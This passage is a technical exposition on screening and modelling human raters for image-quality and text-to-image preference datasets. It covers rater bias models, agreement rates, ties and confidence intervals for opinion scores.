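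$$\hat\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i v_i^{-2}\,(u_{ij}-\Delta_i)}{\sum_i v_i^{-2}}$$

and repeats the steps until the values stop changing. On the first pass through the table, G's bias comes out at −1.3 points. H's inconsistency is 1.92 and A's is 0.39, and because the weight depends on the square, A's scores count about 24 times as much as H's. H stays in the panel but hardly affects the result.

The ITU has since added this method to BT.500 for crowdsourced and multi-laboratory tests, for which it considers the older procedures often unsuitable.

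The model cannot separate a bias that all raters share from the quality of the images. Adding half a point to every rater's bias and subtracting half a point from every image's quality leaves the predicted scores unchanged. To get a single answer, the team requires the biases to add up to zero, which puts any shared bias into the quality scores. The team acknowledges that this amounts to assuming a random sample of observers with no collective leaning. The method can therefore correct for one severe rater, but if the whole panel overrates saturated colours, saturated images will get inflated quality scores.

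### Reliability models for choices between pairs

Preference datasets mostly contain choices, which have no distance from a mean as numerical scores do, so a rater's reliability has to be estimated from the pattern of their choices. The Dawid–Skene model, introduced in 1979, works for labels of any kind. It estimates how often each rater reports each label when a given label is correct, uses those error rates to infer the most probable correct labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

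For pairs, a natural starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats all raters as equally reliable. *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) notes that it performs badly with crowds for that reason, and describes an extension from 2013 called CrowdBT. Rater $k$ gets a reliability $\eta_k$ between 0 and 1, and prefers image $i$ to image $j$ with probability

$$P_k(i \succ j) = \eta_k\,\sigma(s_i-s_j) + (1-\eta_k)\,\sigma(s_j-s_i)$$

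where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the images' scores. Take the earlier example in which the elf-eared cat leads the blurry one by 0.8. A rater with $\eta = 1$ chooses it 69% of the time, as in the ordinary model. At $\eta = 0.5$ the figure is 50% whatever the gap, so the model learns nothing from that rater. A rater with $\eta = 0$ chooses the elf-eared cat only 31% of the time. The model reads that rater's votes backwards, which is right for somebody who misunderstood which button meant "better".

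Another approach multiplies the score gap by a rater's precision $\gamma_k$, so the probability becomes $\sigma(\gamma_k(s_i-s_j))$. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares CrowdBT with models of this kind, in which a rater with a very small $\gamma$ chooses almost at random and has little influence. The two versions describe different kinds of error. Even with a huge gap of 8, a rater with $\eta = 0.9$ picks the worse image one time in ten, like someone who sometimes clicks without looking. A rater with $\gamma = 0.5$ gets that pair right 98% of the time but the two cats only 60% of the time, because that rater pays attention but can't tell similar images apart very well.

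*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds uncertainty estimates so that a rater with few votes doesn't get a confident reliability score. It proposes its method to replace the simpler rater model in CLIC, an image-compression contest.

All these models require a record of who cast each vote, so they can't be used on HPD v2's training labels. They also require some way to compare raters. Pick-a-Pic's users mostly judged different pictures, so they have few pairs in common on which to compare them. A developer could substitute a reward model's predictions for other people's votes, but this would measure how far each user agrees with the reward model.

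### A stress test of outlier detectors

Researchers usually test screening methods by adding random scores to a clean dataset. In *Adversarial Stress Testing of Outlier Detection in Subjective Image Quality Assessment*, Saupe (2025) looked for the worst case instead. He fitted the bias-and-inconsistency model to KonIQ-10k, a large set of rated photographs, and used the fitted model to simulate 250 panels, each with 30 raters scoring 20 images. Because the ratings were simulated, he knew the true quality of every image. He then added five attackers to each panel. A genetic algorithm chose their scores over 300 generations, keeping and recombining the sets that did the most damage.

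The errors below are root-mean-square errors in points on the five-point scale. With no attackers and no screening, the average error was 0.115.

| Method | Error with five random clickers | Error with five attackers | Reliable raters removed under attack | Attackers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | Not reported | 0.372 | 0% | 100% |
| BT.500, kurtosis | 0.143 | 0.373 | 2% | 100% |
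| BT.500, correlation with the mean | 0.129 | 0.432 | 23% | 97% |
| P.910, correlation with the mean | 0.287 | 1.582 | 93% | 39% |
| Bias-and-inconsistency model | 0.124 | 0.351 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Average distance from the mean | Not reported | 0.212 | 5% | 48% |

The kurtosis procedure missed every attacker and did no better than leaving everyone in. Judging by its rules, an attacker could get past it by staying just inside the cut-off or by erring mostly in one direction. P.910's method removes the rater who correlates least with the panel, recalculates the mean, and repeats until everyone left has a correlation of at least 0.75. It removed 93% of the honest raters, though Saupe points out that ITU set this threshold for entertainment video and that a lower one might work better for his photographs. His own simple rule did much better. It drops any rater whose scores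 are, on average, more than one standard deviation away from each image's mean.

On continuous scales, attackers could also dominate the weighted model. In 245 of 250 simulations, one attacker ended up with all the weight. If the estimated qualities match one rater's scores exactly, that rater's inconsistency is zero, so their weight becomes infinite and further iterations don't change the estimates.

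These attacks are extreme cases, since the attackers' scores came from a search that used the true quality of every image. Three of the four standard methods kept the error below 0.15 against random clickers, who are a much more ordinary problem. But against a soft version of the correlation method, the attackers mostly gave a 1 to images below the middle of the scale and a 5 to the rest, and an honest rater who thinks in extremes could produce the same harmful pattern.

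Saupe's simulations cover only ratings. He names pairwise comparisons, the kind of label that image generators learn from, as a natural next step, so no comparable result exists for them yet.

### Questions with a right answer

An experimenter can screen raters with control questions, whose answers are known, instead of comparing raters with one another. These questions are easy to make for compression studies because when the same software makes two files from one photograph, the smaller file has normally lost more information.

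In the JPEG AI study, Jenadeleh and colleagues used this key for the accuracy half of their screening and gave half a point for "not sure". They weighted easy comparisons more heavily than hard ones for both accuracy and consistency, which makes sense because missing an obvious difference is better evidence of carelessness. Each batch also had ten trap questions that paired the most compressed version of an image with the original.

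In the plain comparisons, 51 of 98 batches failed, against 46 of 600 in the boosted ones. Many workers in the plain comparisons probably couldn't see the differences, so the high failure rate doesn't mean that half of them were careless. Some batches would also fail even if every worker tried hard, because the team set the pass mark with Otsu's method, which puts the line wherever it best divides the scores into a high group and a low group.

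Raters of generated images can be given fewer control questions, because choosing between two attractive pictures of a horned cat is a matter of opinion. Some narrower questions have nearly objective answers. In *TIQA*, Koltsov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) asked raters how well generators had drawn lettering, ignoring spelling and meaning. Broken strokes and malformed letters are visible defects, so the team could write an exam with fixed answers. Raters had to get at least 8 of 10 questions right, and the team later used verification questions to filter out poor answers. About 4,500 people contributed more than 500,000 scores.

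A preference study could include control questions that pair an image with a heavily blurred copy, or with a picture made for a different prompt. These catch raters who aren't looking, but an experimenter can't use them to decide whose judgement to trust on a close pair. For a control question to do that, somebody would have to decide which of the two close images is better, and the question would then test agreement with that person.

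### How the preference datasets checked their raters

Pick-a-Pic bans users for clicking too fast. These bans don't depend on a rater's taste, but they miss anyone who clicks at random slowly. ImageRewardDB uses software to compare each rater's rankings with the same rater's scores. This catches misclicks, but a careless rater can pass by making the rankings and scores agree.

For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues gave applicants a trial of 300 groups of images. Seven checkers reviewed at least 10% of the tasks to see whether an applicant's top choice was among the checkers' own top two. This test is lenient, because a guesser would succeed half the time on a group of four images. The team set no fixed pass mark, because preference is subjective, and could hire an applicant who scored poorly but explained the choices well. It hired 61% of applicants and continued with spot tests afterwards. Asking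 for an explanation is slow and depends on the checker's judgement, but it can separate carelessness from unusual taste, which an agreement score can't.

HPDv3's exam was stricter. Ma and colleagues had 20 professional artists label 600 pairs, and recruits had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. Someone guessing at random would pass 0.6% of the time. But the artists reached only 80% convergence. If that means an artist typically agrees with the group's answer on 80% of pairs, a typical artist would fail the exam 37% of the time. A recruit who agrees with the artists on 70% of pairs would fail 76% of the time, even if they considered every pair carefully.

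The exam therefore selects raters for taste as well as attention. The team may have wanted this, since it emphasised expertise, but it means that some of the high agreement in the finished dataset comes from choosing people who already agreed. The exam didn't apply to the Midjourney users whose choices make up part of HPDv3.

### Raters who contradict themselves

None of these checks asked a rater the same question twice, and evidence from text ratings suggests that this is an important omission. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of ratings on 100-point scales, PRISM for chatbot replies and PluriHarms for the harmfulness of prompts. Where one person had rated two very similar items, they counted a difference of 15 points or more as a conflict. They found conflicts in 136 of 683 cases in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

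Some of those items were similar but not equivalent, so not every conflict is a contradiction. The team also picked out PluriHarms prompts that meant the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings for these prompts still differed by more than 30 points. One PRISM rater rated the same exchange of greetings three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 points.

The team sorted 44 conflicting ratings of identical PRISM items by their probable cause. It attributed 25 to the rater having no real opinion and 14 to the rater forming an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed important. The team chose these cases because they conflicted, so the counts don't measure how common either cause is among ratings in general.

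Contradictions also persisted among raters who passed attention checks, so careless reading doesn't fully explain them. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency shifts scores in one direction instead of cancelling out. Part of this pattern may come from the scale's ceiling. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so a consistency test may favour raters who stay near the top.

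It is unclear how much of this carries over to images. Choosing between two pictures is a more direct task than giving a number for harm, and people may have firmer feelings about a blurry cat than about a greeting. But many image pairs are close, and a rater may well make up a reason to choose between them. To find out, a developer would only need to show raters some pairs again a few days later.

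### Carelessness or minority taste

The main objection to screening raters by agreement is that it can't distinguish careless raters from careful ones whose taste differs from the majority's. Suppose an exam has 20 pairs of images. In 15 pairs, one image has an obvious flaw, and every attentive rater avoids it 95% of the time. The other five pairs set a glossy image against a plain one. Seventy per cent of applicants prefer glossy images and 30% prefer plain ones, and each group chooses its favourite 95% of the time. If the answer key follows the majority and the pass mark is 16, over 99% of attentive applicants who prefer glossy images would pass, but only about 11% of those who prefer plain ones would.

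| Applicant | Expected score out of 20 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive, prefers glossy | 19 | 99.7% |
| Attentive, prefers plain | 14.5 | 11% |
| Guesses | 10 | 0.6% |

The exam keeps out guessers, but it also cuts the share of people who prefer plain images from 30% of attentive applicants to about 5% of those who pass. Attentive applicants would choose a glossy image over a plain one in 68% of votes, compared with 91% for raters who pass. The labels look more consistent, but they are now biased toward glossy images because the exam has removed most of the people who prefer plain ones. If that preference is more common in some countries or age groups, the exam also reduces those groups' share of the pool.

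Weighting raters by reliability is less drastic than removing them, but it can also penalize unusual taste. CrowdBT gives a rater who often disagrees with the others a lower reliability score, $\eta$. If most pairs in a set contain one glossy and one plain image, and most raters prefer the glossy one, the $\eta$ of someone who prefers plain images could fall below 0.5. The model would then treat that person's votes for plain images as evidence for glossy ones. Giving suspect labels less weight during tuning can also penalize unusual taste if labels are marked as suspect only because they are unusual.

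Repeated questions avoid much of this problem because they compare each rater's answers only with that rater's own. In the invented exam, an attentive person who sees a pair twice, with the sides swapped, picks the same image both times about 90% of the time, whether they prefer glossy or plain images, compared with half the time for a guesser. If a developer repeats ten pairs and requires at least eight matches, about 94% of attentive raters pass, whichever style they prefer, and about 5% of guessers do. BT.500 suggests repeating some images between sessions to check coherence.

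If raters are screened by showing them the same pair of images twice, they should have a clear preference between the two images. Someone with a 69% chance of choosing one image each time will give matching answers only 57% of the time, which is hard to tell apart from the 50% expected from guessing. A pair that is easy for one person may be close for another, so a developer should use a range of pairs and allow for some honest changes of mind. The second showing should come long enough after the first that the rater has forgotten the answer.

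Raters can also be consistent without being careful. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a rater who always understands the question differently from everyone else will pass every consistency check. A worker who always chose the brighter picture would also give the same answer each time. A few control pairs in which the brighter picture shows the wrong subject would expose that habit, without requiring raters to agree about gloss.

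## Agreement between raters and ambiguous pairs

Screening can remove people who click at random, but the careful raters who remain still disagree. The simplest way to measure how much is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which two raters choose the same image from a pair. Two people who are guessing agree half the time, so an agreement rate of 50% means the labels carry no information.

### Agreement in HPD v2

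HPD v2's test set is well suited to measuring agreement because ten people ranked every group of images. Wu and colleagues found that two raters agreed on 78.1% of pairs overall, but agreement depended heavily on which generators made the images. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0.

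The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern. If a share $p$ of the population prefers one image, two raters agree when both choose it or both reject it:

$$\text{agreement} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For two equally good images, $p$ is 0.5 and agreement is 50%. As the preference for one image grows, $p$ and agreement both rise towards 100%, but agreement stays below $p$. For example, 69% of people prefer the elf-eared cat, but raters agree on that pair only 57% of the time. If every pair in a comparison had the same score gap, that gap would be 1.24 for 65.2% agreement and 3.29 for 93.1%.

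Scores from Wu and colleagues' reward model, HPS v2, show a similar pattern, in that raters generally agree more when the difference in score is larger. The average scores across four styles of image are 26.95 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 27.17 for 2.0 and 23.55 for GLIDE. HPS v2 was trained on preferences from the same pool of raters, so it isn't an independent measure of quality.

The 78.1% agreement reflects the mix of generators in the test set, which differs from the mix in the training set. The training images come only from CogView2, DALL·E 2, the two versions of Stable Diffusion, and COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. In the test set, agreement for the ten pairings of these five sources ranged from 62.1% to 71.0%, with a simple average of 66.3%. Each group of training images had only one rater, so agreement on the training set can't be measured, but about two-thirds is a better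 guess than 78.1%. Raters saw four training images at a time instead of nine, which may have made their job a little easier.

### ImageRewardDB and HPDv3

Agreement was also about two-thirds in ImageRewardDB, the other 2023 dataset with a published figure. Xu and colleagues had several people judge the same 778 pairs from 40 prompts, and two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time. Two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. All the images in the dataset came from Stable Diffusion, so raters seldom compared an image with one from an obviously weaker generator.

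Ma and colleagues report an average "convergence" of 76.5% for HPDv3, against 59.9% for HPD v2. They define convergence only loosely, as an assessment of agreement among annotators on pairs with the same prompt, and give no formula. It is a different measure from the plain agreement rate, since otherwise HPD v2's convergence would be close to the 78.1% agreement that Wu and colleagues report. Correcting that agreement rate $a$ for chance, as $2a-1$, gives 56.2%, which is closer to 59.9% but still doesn't match.

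It is also unclear which HPDv3 pairs the 76.5% covers. Ma and colleagues describe a threshold of 90% agreement for each pair. If every pair met it, two raters would agree at least about 80% of the time, and the average share of raters on the winning side would be even higher. The 76.5% must therefore include pairs that failed the threshold or measure something else.

The comparison suggests that HPDv3's raters agreed more often, since the same team applied the same measure to both datasets. But the artists' exam and HPDv3's wider range of image quality would both raise agreement even if nobody judged more carefully.

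### What agreement implies about a single label

A developer needs to know how often one rater's label matches the majority label. The agreement rate between two raters limits that number. This assumes that raters are independent and exchangeable, meaning that each is like a random draw from one population.

Let $p_i$ be the share of the population on the majority side of pair $i$, so that $p_i$ is at least 0.5. A single label is then correct with probability $p_i$, and two raters agree with probability $a_i = p_i^2 + (1-p_i)^2$. Solving for $p_i$ gives

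$$p_i = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a_i-1}}{2}$$

On a graph, this is a curve that rises from 50% accuracy at 50% agreement to 100% at 100%, bulging above the straight line between those points. Each pair lies somewhere on the curve, and the average of many points on it must lie between the line and the curve. If $a$ is the average agreement rate, it follows that

$$a \;\le\; \text{label accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

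Accuracy is at its upper limit when all pairs are equally difficult, and at its lower limit when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. With agreement of 65.2%, the lower limit would mean that 30.4% of pairs are unanimous and 69.6% are evenly split. An evenly split pair has no majority to match, so half of its labels count as wrong however careful the raters were.

| Comparison | Agreement rate | Possible accuracy of a single label |
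|---|---|---|
| HPD v2 test set, all pairs | 78.1% | 78.1% to 87.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 against GLIDE | 93.1% | 93.1% to 96.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 against 2.0 | 65.2% | 65.2% to 77.6% |
| HPD v2, the five sources used in training | 66.3% | 66.3% to 78.5% |
| ImageRewardDB | 65.3% | 65.3% to 77.7% |

This implies that between a fifth and a third of the labels in the HPD v2 training set differ from the majority label, if the training pairs resemble the matching test pairs.

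Wu and colleagues also compared single raters with the average ranking and found a match of 85.0%, within the range of 78.1% to 87.5%. Together with the agreement rate, this implies that the majority's share varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The true accuracy may be a little lower, because Wu and colleagues do not specify whether the average includes the rater's own ranking. If it does, raters are partly being compared with themselves. On an evenly split pair, a member of a ten-person panel would side with its majority 62% of the time, rather than 50%, because their own vote counts towards it.

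The corresponding figure for ImageRewardDB is inconsistent with these assumptions. Xu and colleagues report that an annotator matches the annotators' majority 53.9% of the time, while two annotators agree 65.3% of the time. The majority ought to be easier to match than another individual. If seven of ten people choose one image, for example, a rater matches the majority 70% of the time and another rater 53% of the time. This holds for any complete set of votes, even if the raters are not independent.

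Elsewhere in Xu and colleagues' table, the researchers agreed more often with the annotators' majority (73.4%) than with individual annotators (65.3%), as expected. The 53.9% figure could be a misprint or the result of how the team counted ties. Wu and colleagues repeat it in their comparison of humans with reward models, but it isn't a reliable estimate of label accuracy.

Accuracy here only means matching the majority, so a high agreement rate limits random error but not shared bias.

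### Close images, vague prompts and conflicting criteria

Some pairs divide raters because the images are about equally good. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* counted 14.2% of Pick-a-Pic comparisons as near-ties and found a median margin of 0.045 among them. At that margin, two raters would agree barely more than half the time, whether the margin is the distance from an even split or the difference between the two vote shares.

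Scores on a fine scale can hide near-ties. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, a 2026 paper, notes that people often like several images equally but rarely give them the same number. If an evaluation treats every difference as a preference, the model often has to predict random noise. When the researchers left out pairs with close scores, prediction accuracy rose steadily as they widened the minimum gap, up to the distance between neighbouring labelled points on the rating scale. Any reasonable predictor would do better without close pairs, so the rise doesn't prove that the small differences were pure noise, but it shows how much of the apparent failure comes from them.

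Vague prompts cause a different kind of disagreement because raters have to guess what the user wanted. In *Offline Evaluation of Set-Based Text-to-Image Generation*, Arabzadeh, Diaz and He (2024) had three people compare each pair of eight-image grids and choose the better one or a tie. All three agreed for 63.5% of short photo captions, 68.6% of long descriptions and only 45.8% of prompts from real users. This works out to two people agreeing about 71%, 76% and 62% of the time. Because of the tie option, chance agreement is below 50%, so these rates are not directly comparable with those for HPD v2.

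Near-ties explain some of the disagreement between raters, but not all of it. For real users' prompts, raters called the image grids the same in over 36% of comparisons between a generator and a smaller version of it, and two raters agreed only 53% of the time. When the same study compared two different generators, raters declared ties least often for users' prompts (12%, against 26% for short captions), yet they also agreed least on those prompts. They evidently saw differences between the grids but disagreed about which was better. Arabzadeh and colleagues suggest that users' prompts call for a particular mood or style, which captions seldom do. Prompt selection may also have contributed, since the team used only prompts for which both generators had earned positive feedback from users.

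ImageRewardDB has a checkbox for prompts whose intent is unclear, such as "a brand new medium". Raters who still find some meaning in such a prompt have to infer what the user wanted, and may reasonably disagree.

Longer prompts reduce guesswork but don't eliminate ties. *TIT-Score* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes LPG-Bench, a benchmark with 200 prompts averaging more than 250 words. Fifteen trained annotators judged only which image followed the text better. The 200 prompts and 13 generators give 15,600 possible image pairs, of which 12,832 had a winner. If the rankings cover every pair, about 18% were ties.

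Raters who understand a prompt in the same way can also disagree about how much weight to give it relative to the look of the picture. CogView2 may be an example, since Wu and colleagues observe that its images are attractive but that it is harder to control. Its average HPS v2 score differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4's by 0.48, about twice the gap between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, so raters should have agreed more often when comparing CogView2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They agreed slightly less often, at 62.1%. Some may have preferred the more attractive picture and others the one that matched the text.

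The guidelines address such conflicts but leave room for judgement. HPD v2's raters should consider the prompt when two images are similarly appealing, and ImageRewardDB's raters may put prompt match ahead of fidelity when an image matches the text clearly better and is only slightly lower in fidelity. Careful raters will interpret "similar", "clearly" and "slightly" differently. A stricter rule would raise agreement, but only because raters were following the rule, so the increase would not show the developer what people like.

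The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether raters find two images nearly equal or judge them by different criteria. Suppose one image shows a cat with horns and the other is more beautiful. Half of all raters put horns first, half put beauty first, and each person follows their own priority 95% of the time. Two different raters then agree 50% of the time, the same as if everyone were guessing. Asking each rater the same question again would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm priorities would mostly repeat their answer.

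### The prompt's author and the onlooker

Pick-a-Pic's users judge images for their own prompts. To test how well other people can reproduce those choices, Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to judge pairs from the test set. Each judgment received one point if it matched the user's label, half a point if exactly one of the two labels was a tie, and zero otherwise. The friends and colleagues scored 68.0%.

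Chance on this measure is 56.8% rather than 50%, probably because always answering "tie" earns half a point on every pair with a winner and a full point on every tie. That strategy scores 56.8% if 13.6% of the labels are ties. The outsiders' score was therefore only about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

Kirstain and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the outsiders being "oblivious" to the prompt writer's context, idea and motivation. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate missing context from ordinary disagreement. Two outsiders in the ImageRewardDB test agreed on only about 65% of pairs, even though no writer's private intention was involved. The Pick-a-Pic prompt writers might also have failed to match their own earlier choices, but nobody checked. And PickScore, which had no access to the writer's intention either, scored 70.5%, so some of the outsiders'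 shortfall must have another cause.

A single label can be hard to interpret, as one pair from Pick-a-Pic shows. For the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration", the Pick-a-Pic user chose the right-hand image. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, showed the pair to 25 people and asked them to consider both beauty and how well each image matched the prompt. Eighteen preferred the left-hand image and seven the right. Two of these people picked at random would agree 58% of the time.

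If 25 votes are enough to identify the majority, the user's label for the cat girl pair is in the minority. Zhang and colleagues count this as a difference of taste, unlike the pair showing the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, where they thought the user had chosen the obviously worse picture. Another possibility is that the cat girl user wanted exactly what the right-hand image contains, since the prompt doesn't specify how much of the cat should remain.

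More votes from onlookers would not reveal what the prompt's author intended, because all the onlookers lack the same information. This is a shared bias if a developer wants the generator to satisfy the person typing, and one label from the author may then be more useful than many from outsiders. If the goal is to please a general audience, the author's private intention is another source of label noise.

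### Forced choices, ties and separate ratings

Datasets record ambiguous pairs in different ways, and each way discards something.

| Question format | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A slight leaning, if the rater has one | Whether the rater was guessing |
| Choice with a tie option | The rater's judgement that neither image clearly wins | Slight leanings, and the reason for the tie |
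| Separate rating for each criterion | Which image is better in which respect | How the rater would weigh the criteria against each other |

When raters must choose one image from each pair, a near-tie looks the same in the dataset as a clear win, unless the pair gets enough votes for the split to show how close it was.

A tie option lets raters say they can't choose, but raters vary in how large a difference they need before they pick a winner. A tie can also mean that both images are good, that both are bad, or that one is prettier and the other closer to the prompt. Kirstain and colleagues train on ties as evenly split votes, while Xu and colleagues train only on pairs with a winner.

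Ties also make agreement rates harder to compare. Suppose raters split evenly on half the pairs, and on the other half 95% of them prefer the same image. If they must pick an image every time, two raters agree about 70% of the time. If they instead mark all the evenly split pairs as ties and the developer drops those pairs, agreement rises to about 90%, even though no one has judged more carefully. Kirstain and colleagues saw better agreement with a tie option in their pilot, but they did not publish the rates or say how they counted ties, so this effect may account for some of the improvement.

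Rating places each image on a scale instead of picking a winner, and people use scales differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings with pairwise choices. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings on five criteria, once by rating each painting from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between pairs, with ties allowed. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (unrelated rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.795 for the choices and 0.697 for the ratings.

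The choices did better than the ratings in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and criterion, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective criteria such as artistic conception. The experts made about twelve times as many choices as ratings, which could have smoothed out errors, but the advantage remained when the team used equal numbers of each. The team still used ratings on which the experts agreed to set the scale, because choices alone ranked the paintings without showing whether the best one was excellent or merely better than the rest.

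Most generated images are harder to judge than paintings rated by experts with no prompt to match. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes RichHF-18K, a dataset of generated images in which three people scored each image separately on criteria such as plausibility and match to the prompt. All three gave the same score on a five-point scale for only about 25% of the samples, although their scores were within one point for about 85%. A one-point difference can reverse the order of two similar images, so close pairs remain hard to rank even when the question is split into criteria.

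Rating beauty and prompt match separately preserves the reason for a preference. Suppose an image of an elf-eared cat gets 5 for beauty and 2 for prompt match, while a blurry image of a horned cat gets 2 and 4. The elf-eared cat has the higher weighted average only if beauty counts for more than 40% of the total. A developer can choose that weight to suit the product, but can't tell from the ratings which weight the raters would have used.

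ImageRewardDB's raters scored each image's fidelity and its match to the prompt before ranking the images. A developer could use these labels to estimate how much weight the raters gave each criterion when ranking, though the estimate would partly reflect the guidelines the raters were given.

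## Confidence intervals and the number of votes

Even a panel of careful raters is only a sample of the population, so another panel of the same size would give a somewhat different result. A confidence interval estimates the size of this random variation, but it does not account for biases that the raters share.

### Intervals for a mean opinion score

For $N$ ratings with mean $\bar u$ and standard deviation $S$, the usual interval is

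$$\bar u \pm t\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With a large panel, $t$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated a test many times with new raters, about 95% of the intervals would contain the population's mean. With a small panel, $S$ is a rough estimate, so $t$ has to be larger. Hoßfeld, Heegaard and colleagues (2018), in *Confidence Interval Estimators for MOS Values*, note that the ITU recommends taking $t$ from Student's t-distribution when there are fewer than 30 ratings.

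The first image in the earlier screening example had eight scores with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.20. For eight ratings, $t$ is 2.36, so the interval is 3.5 ± 1.0. The population's mean could be anywhere between 2.5 and 4.5. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, halving it takes about four times as many.

Comparing two images is even harder, because both means are uncertain. *Confidence Intervals for Subjective Tests and Objective Metrics* (Pinson, 2020) assessed the confidence intervals of 60 subjective tests. According to the software company Fora Soft, P.910 cites that work for the smallest difference in MOS that a panel can reliably detect: about 0.5 points with 24 raters, 0.7 with 15, 1.1 with nine and 1.5 with six.

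A reward model shouldn't be penalized for misordering two images that raters couldn't separate. *Beyond Correlation* (Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines, 2024) therefore proposes a measure that leaves out pairs whose MOS confidence intervals overlap. This keeps only clear differences, but it is stricter than necessary and discards some real ones. If two images each have 12 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.8, each 95% interval is about ±0.51, so the means must be 1.02 apart before the intervals separate, although a difference of 0.68 is already significant at the 5% level.

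### Why the interval fails near the ends of the scale

If eight raters all give an image a 5, $S$ is zero and the interval is 5 ± 0, which would mean that eight ratings are enough to know the population's mean rating exactly. If one of them gives a 4 instead, the interval runs from 4.58 to 5.17, past the top of the scale. Hoßfeld and colleagues point out that cutting the interval off at 5 is not a correct fix.

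One simulation study generated ratings for 101 true means spread along a five-point scale, 200 times each. Student's t interval contained the true mean 93% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time for the mean where it performed worst. When the simulated raters never used 1 or 5, the lowest coverage for any mean was 28%.

Their remedy treats each rating as four yes-or-no trials, so that a 5 counts as four successes, a 4 as three, and a 1 as none. The researcher calculates an interval for the success rate and converts it back to the rating scale. For example, eight ratings of 5 give 32 successes in 32 trials, and a Wilson interval (explained below) from 4.57 to 5. In the simulations, a slightly more cautious version of this interval contained the true mean at least 93% of the time, wherever on the scale that mean lay. But when raters avoided the ends of the scale, it was wider than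 Student's interval, averaging 0.87 points compared with 0.51.

### The SOS hypothesis

Raters have to agree near the ends of the scale, because a population's mean can be 5 only if everybody votes 5. In the middle they have room to differ. For a mean of $m$ on a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible variance is $(m-1)(5-m)$, which occurs when everyone votes either 1 or 5. In 2011, Hoßfeld, Schatz and Egger proposed that the actual variance is a roughly constant fraction of this maximum across all the images in a test:

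$$S^2(m) = a\,(m-1)(5-m)$$

This is the SOS hypothesis, named after the standard deviation of opinion scores. The constant $a$ ranges from 0, if raters never differ, to 1, if they differ as much as the scale allows. *Systematic Analysis of Experiment Precision Measures and Methods for Experiments Comparison* (2022) describes fitting $a$ by least squares and using it to measure the precision of a whole experiment.

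Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, collect earlier estimates of $a$, with a median of 0.24 over 28 tests of many kinds and 0.15 over six tests of image quality. With $a = 0.15$, the standard deviation is 0.77 at a mean of 3 and 0.51 at a mean of 4.5. A researcher can therefore calculate, before hiring anyone, that a panel of 24 would have confidence intervals of about ±0.33 and ±0.22 at those means.

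Li, Bampis and colleagues acknowledge that their bias-and-inconsistency model, described earlier, gives every image's quality score the same interval width, because it attributes inconsistency to raters and not to images. If the hypothesis is right and the spread shrinks towards the ends of the scale, the intervals are too wide for excellent images and too narrow for mediocre ones.

Hoßfeld and colleagues advise checking the test design if $a$ exceeds 0.25 on a five-point scale, because a hidden factor may be influencing the ratings. With generated images, raters may simply be applying conflicting criteria. If half the raters give the elf-eared cat a 1 for its missing horns and the other half give it a 5 for its looks, $a$ is 1 and the mean is 3, a score that no rater gave.

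### Rating counts in quality datasets

The number of ratings per image also limits how well any automatic score can appear to perform. Even a perfect predictor of the population's mean would not match the average of a few raters. If single ratings have variance $v$ and each image has $n$ of them, Pieper and Voran show that the expected squared error of such a predictor is $v/n$. Its correlation with the measured scores is

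$$r = \sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + v/n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of true quality across the images. Their derivation assumes that the average of enough votes is the true quality, so any shared bias counts as part of the truth.

Across 18 tests, the average variance $v$ on a five-point scale was 0.64. Fourteen of the tests concerned speech, but the two image tests were close to the average, at 0.63 and 0.69. The table compares several datasets of generated images using 0.64 as a known variance, so the critical value $t$ stays at 1.96 even for small panels.

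| Dataset | Ratings per item | Approximate 95% interval | Highest possible correlation, $s = 1$ | Highest possible correlation, $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Eval-100K, training set | 3 | ±0.91 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Q-Eval-100K, test set | 12 | ±0.45 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| AIGIQA-20K | 21 | ±0.34 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| TIQA | 50 | ±0.22 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

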